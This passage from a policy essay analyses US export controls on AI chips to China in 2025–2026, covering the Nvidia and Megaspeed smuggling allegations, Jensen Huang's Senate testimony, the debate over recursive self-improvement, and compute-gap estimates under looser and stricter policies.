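Jensen Huang had not told Nvidia's board about a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Public evidence has neither confirmed nor ruled out those links. He resigned as chief executive on November 12, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the industry as losing its biggest champion. He was chief executive again by December 3. Megaspeed said it took its obligation to follow US export law "extremely seriously", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026).

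The allegations about Megaspeed concern how it got its chips. Chris McGuire, one of the designers of the 2022 rule, summarized press reports about the company for the Council on Foreign Relations in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). By his account, a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS had extended its ban to Chinese companies' offices abroad. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

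Rhodium Group cites other reports that Commerce paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. If that is true, Nvidia's access weakened the enforcement of a rule that officials continued to call vital to national security. BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List on November 23, after the scandal became public.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. The admission is credible because it hurts his own case for selling more freely. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and a Justice Department official said the department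 had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company. McGuire complained that Huang would not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and nobody can estimate the damage to the controls without that number.

Huang also told the senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of his job. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. The White House was thus helping the best-known opponent of tight export controls get his job back within weeks of issuing a strict control.

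The senators agreed that Chinese companies should not have the chips but gave different reasons. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, warning that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, spoke instead of the Chinese military using American AI against the United States. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had also welcomed the November rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Race language was therefore common in Congress by late 2026, but it is easy to adopt, and neither Scott nor Moolenaar explained what winning would mean.

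### The argument over recursive self-improvement

In 2022, at most a few officials were privately concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human help. Rhodium Group now puts it at the center of the debate over chips. AI companies already use AI for much of their programming. People disagree about what would happen if models could design their successors on their own, and whether the first country to get there would gain a decisive lead or only a modest, temporary one.

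Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect a decisive lead, possibly within months, and so want Washington to use its advantage in compute now. Their second reason is that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough that American companies should slow down, those companies can safely do so only if China slows down too. This argument for restricting chips to avoid a race resembles the "arms control" agenda that The Japan Times attributed to some Biden officials in 2023.

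Huang and others see self-improvement as an ordinary step in AI's development. They think tighter controls would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, when the United States could instead keep China dependent on American chips. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies.

Rhodium Group estimated how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the US government enforces the rental limits, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

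| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip industry grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Huang's side predicts that strict controls will make China's industry grow faster. If so, the choice is between looser controls with slow Chinese growth and stricter controls with fast growth. The gap in 2030 is 5 to 1 either way, but the gap in 2027 is much larger under stricter controls. On these estimates, someone who expects the decisive period to come soon should favor strict controls even if Huang is right about how China will respond. Someone who expects no such period may reasonably prefer the sales and whatever leverage they bring.

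It is much less clear that this argument influenced the people who wrote the November rule. BIS did not mention recursive self-improvement in its statement of purpose, and the White House has since described the policy as a way to keep the best chips for American innovators and away from "Chinese shell companies". Officials who expected a decisive lead within months would also have had little reason to leave H200 licenses available.

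### How the predictions did

| Account | What it predicted for 2025 and 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | No sales of chips that train large models, and a quick end to renting | BIS licensed the H200, and renting stayed open until November 2026. The best chips stayed banned |
| Containment | Restrictions that grow with China's industry | The administration released design software, the H20 and the H200, and exempted recommender systems |
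| Defense | No security control offered in a trade deal | The administration offered several, but kept military buyers out |
| Bureaucratic | Policy that changes with the agency in charge | It did, though a weakened bureaucracy produced larger swings, and the Treasury changed sides |
| Bargaining | Releases in return for concessions or money | This is what happened in 2025. The November 2026 rule fits less well |

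The bargaining account clearly fits the events of 2025 best. It was the only one to predict that the government would restrict design software and lift the restriction two months later. But it would not easily have predicted that Blackwell would stay off the market, or that the administration would end the period with a new restriction for which it had obtained nothing.

Congress may soon limit the president's ability to bargain with China over chips. McGuire expects it to pass a bill by the end of 2026 that would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. Legislators would have little need for such a bill if they trusted the administration to keep the controls out of trade talks.

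### Why these motives cannot be read back into 2022

Trump's sale of permission to export the H20 does not show that the controls were about money and leverage from the start, mainly because different people made the two decisions. Before Trump struck the Nvidia deal, his administration had dismissed Feith and closed the directorate that designed the 2022 rule. A later president could have sold export permission whether the rule's designers wanted to reach AGI first, weaken China's army or weaken its economy. The sale is about equally likely under each explanation, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

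A government can also use a legal tool for a purpose its makers did not intend. Biden's officials reused the Huawei rule to limit AI training across China, but that is not evidence that the officials who wrote it in 2020 were thinking about language models. By 2025 the chip controls were in force and China badly wanted them lifted, so they were useful in a negotiation whatever the original reasons for adopting them.

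It would also be a mistake to read the arguments of 2026 back into the planning of 2021. In 2026 senators talk about a race for machine intelligence, and AI companies argue in public about self-improving models. Those arguments draw on years of progress that Sullivan's staff could only guess at, because they were planning before ChatGPT, when models could do far less.

The trades of 2025 can still help explain the 2022 controls because they draw attention to earlier evidence. Before taking office, Saif Khan suggested bargaining over chip subsidies, so at least one of the controls' designers had considered trading controls away. Sullivan told The Wire China in 2025 that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation," but this is weaker evidence because Trump had already begun to negotiate.
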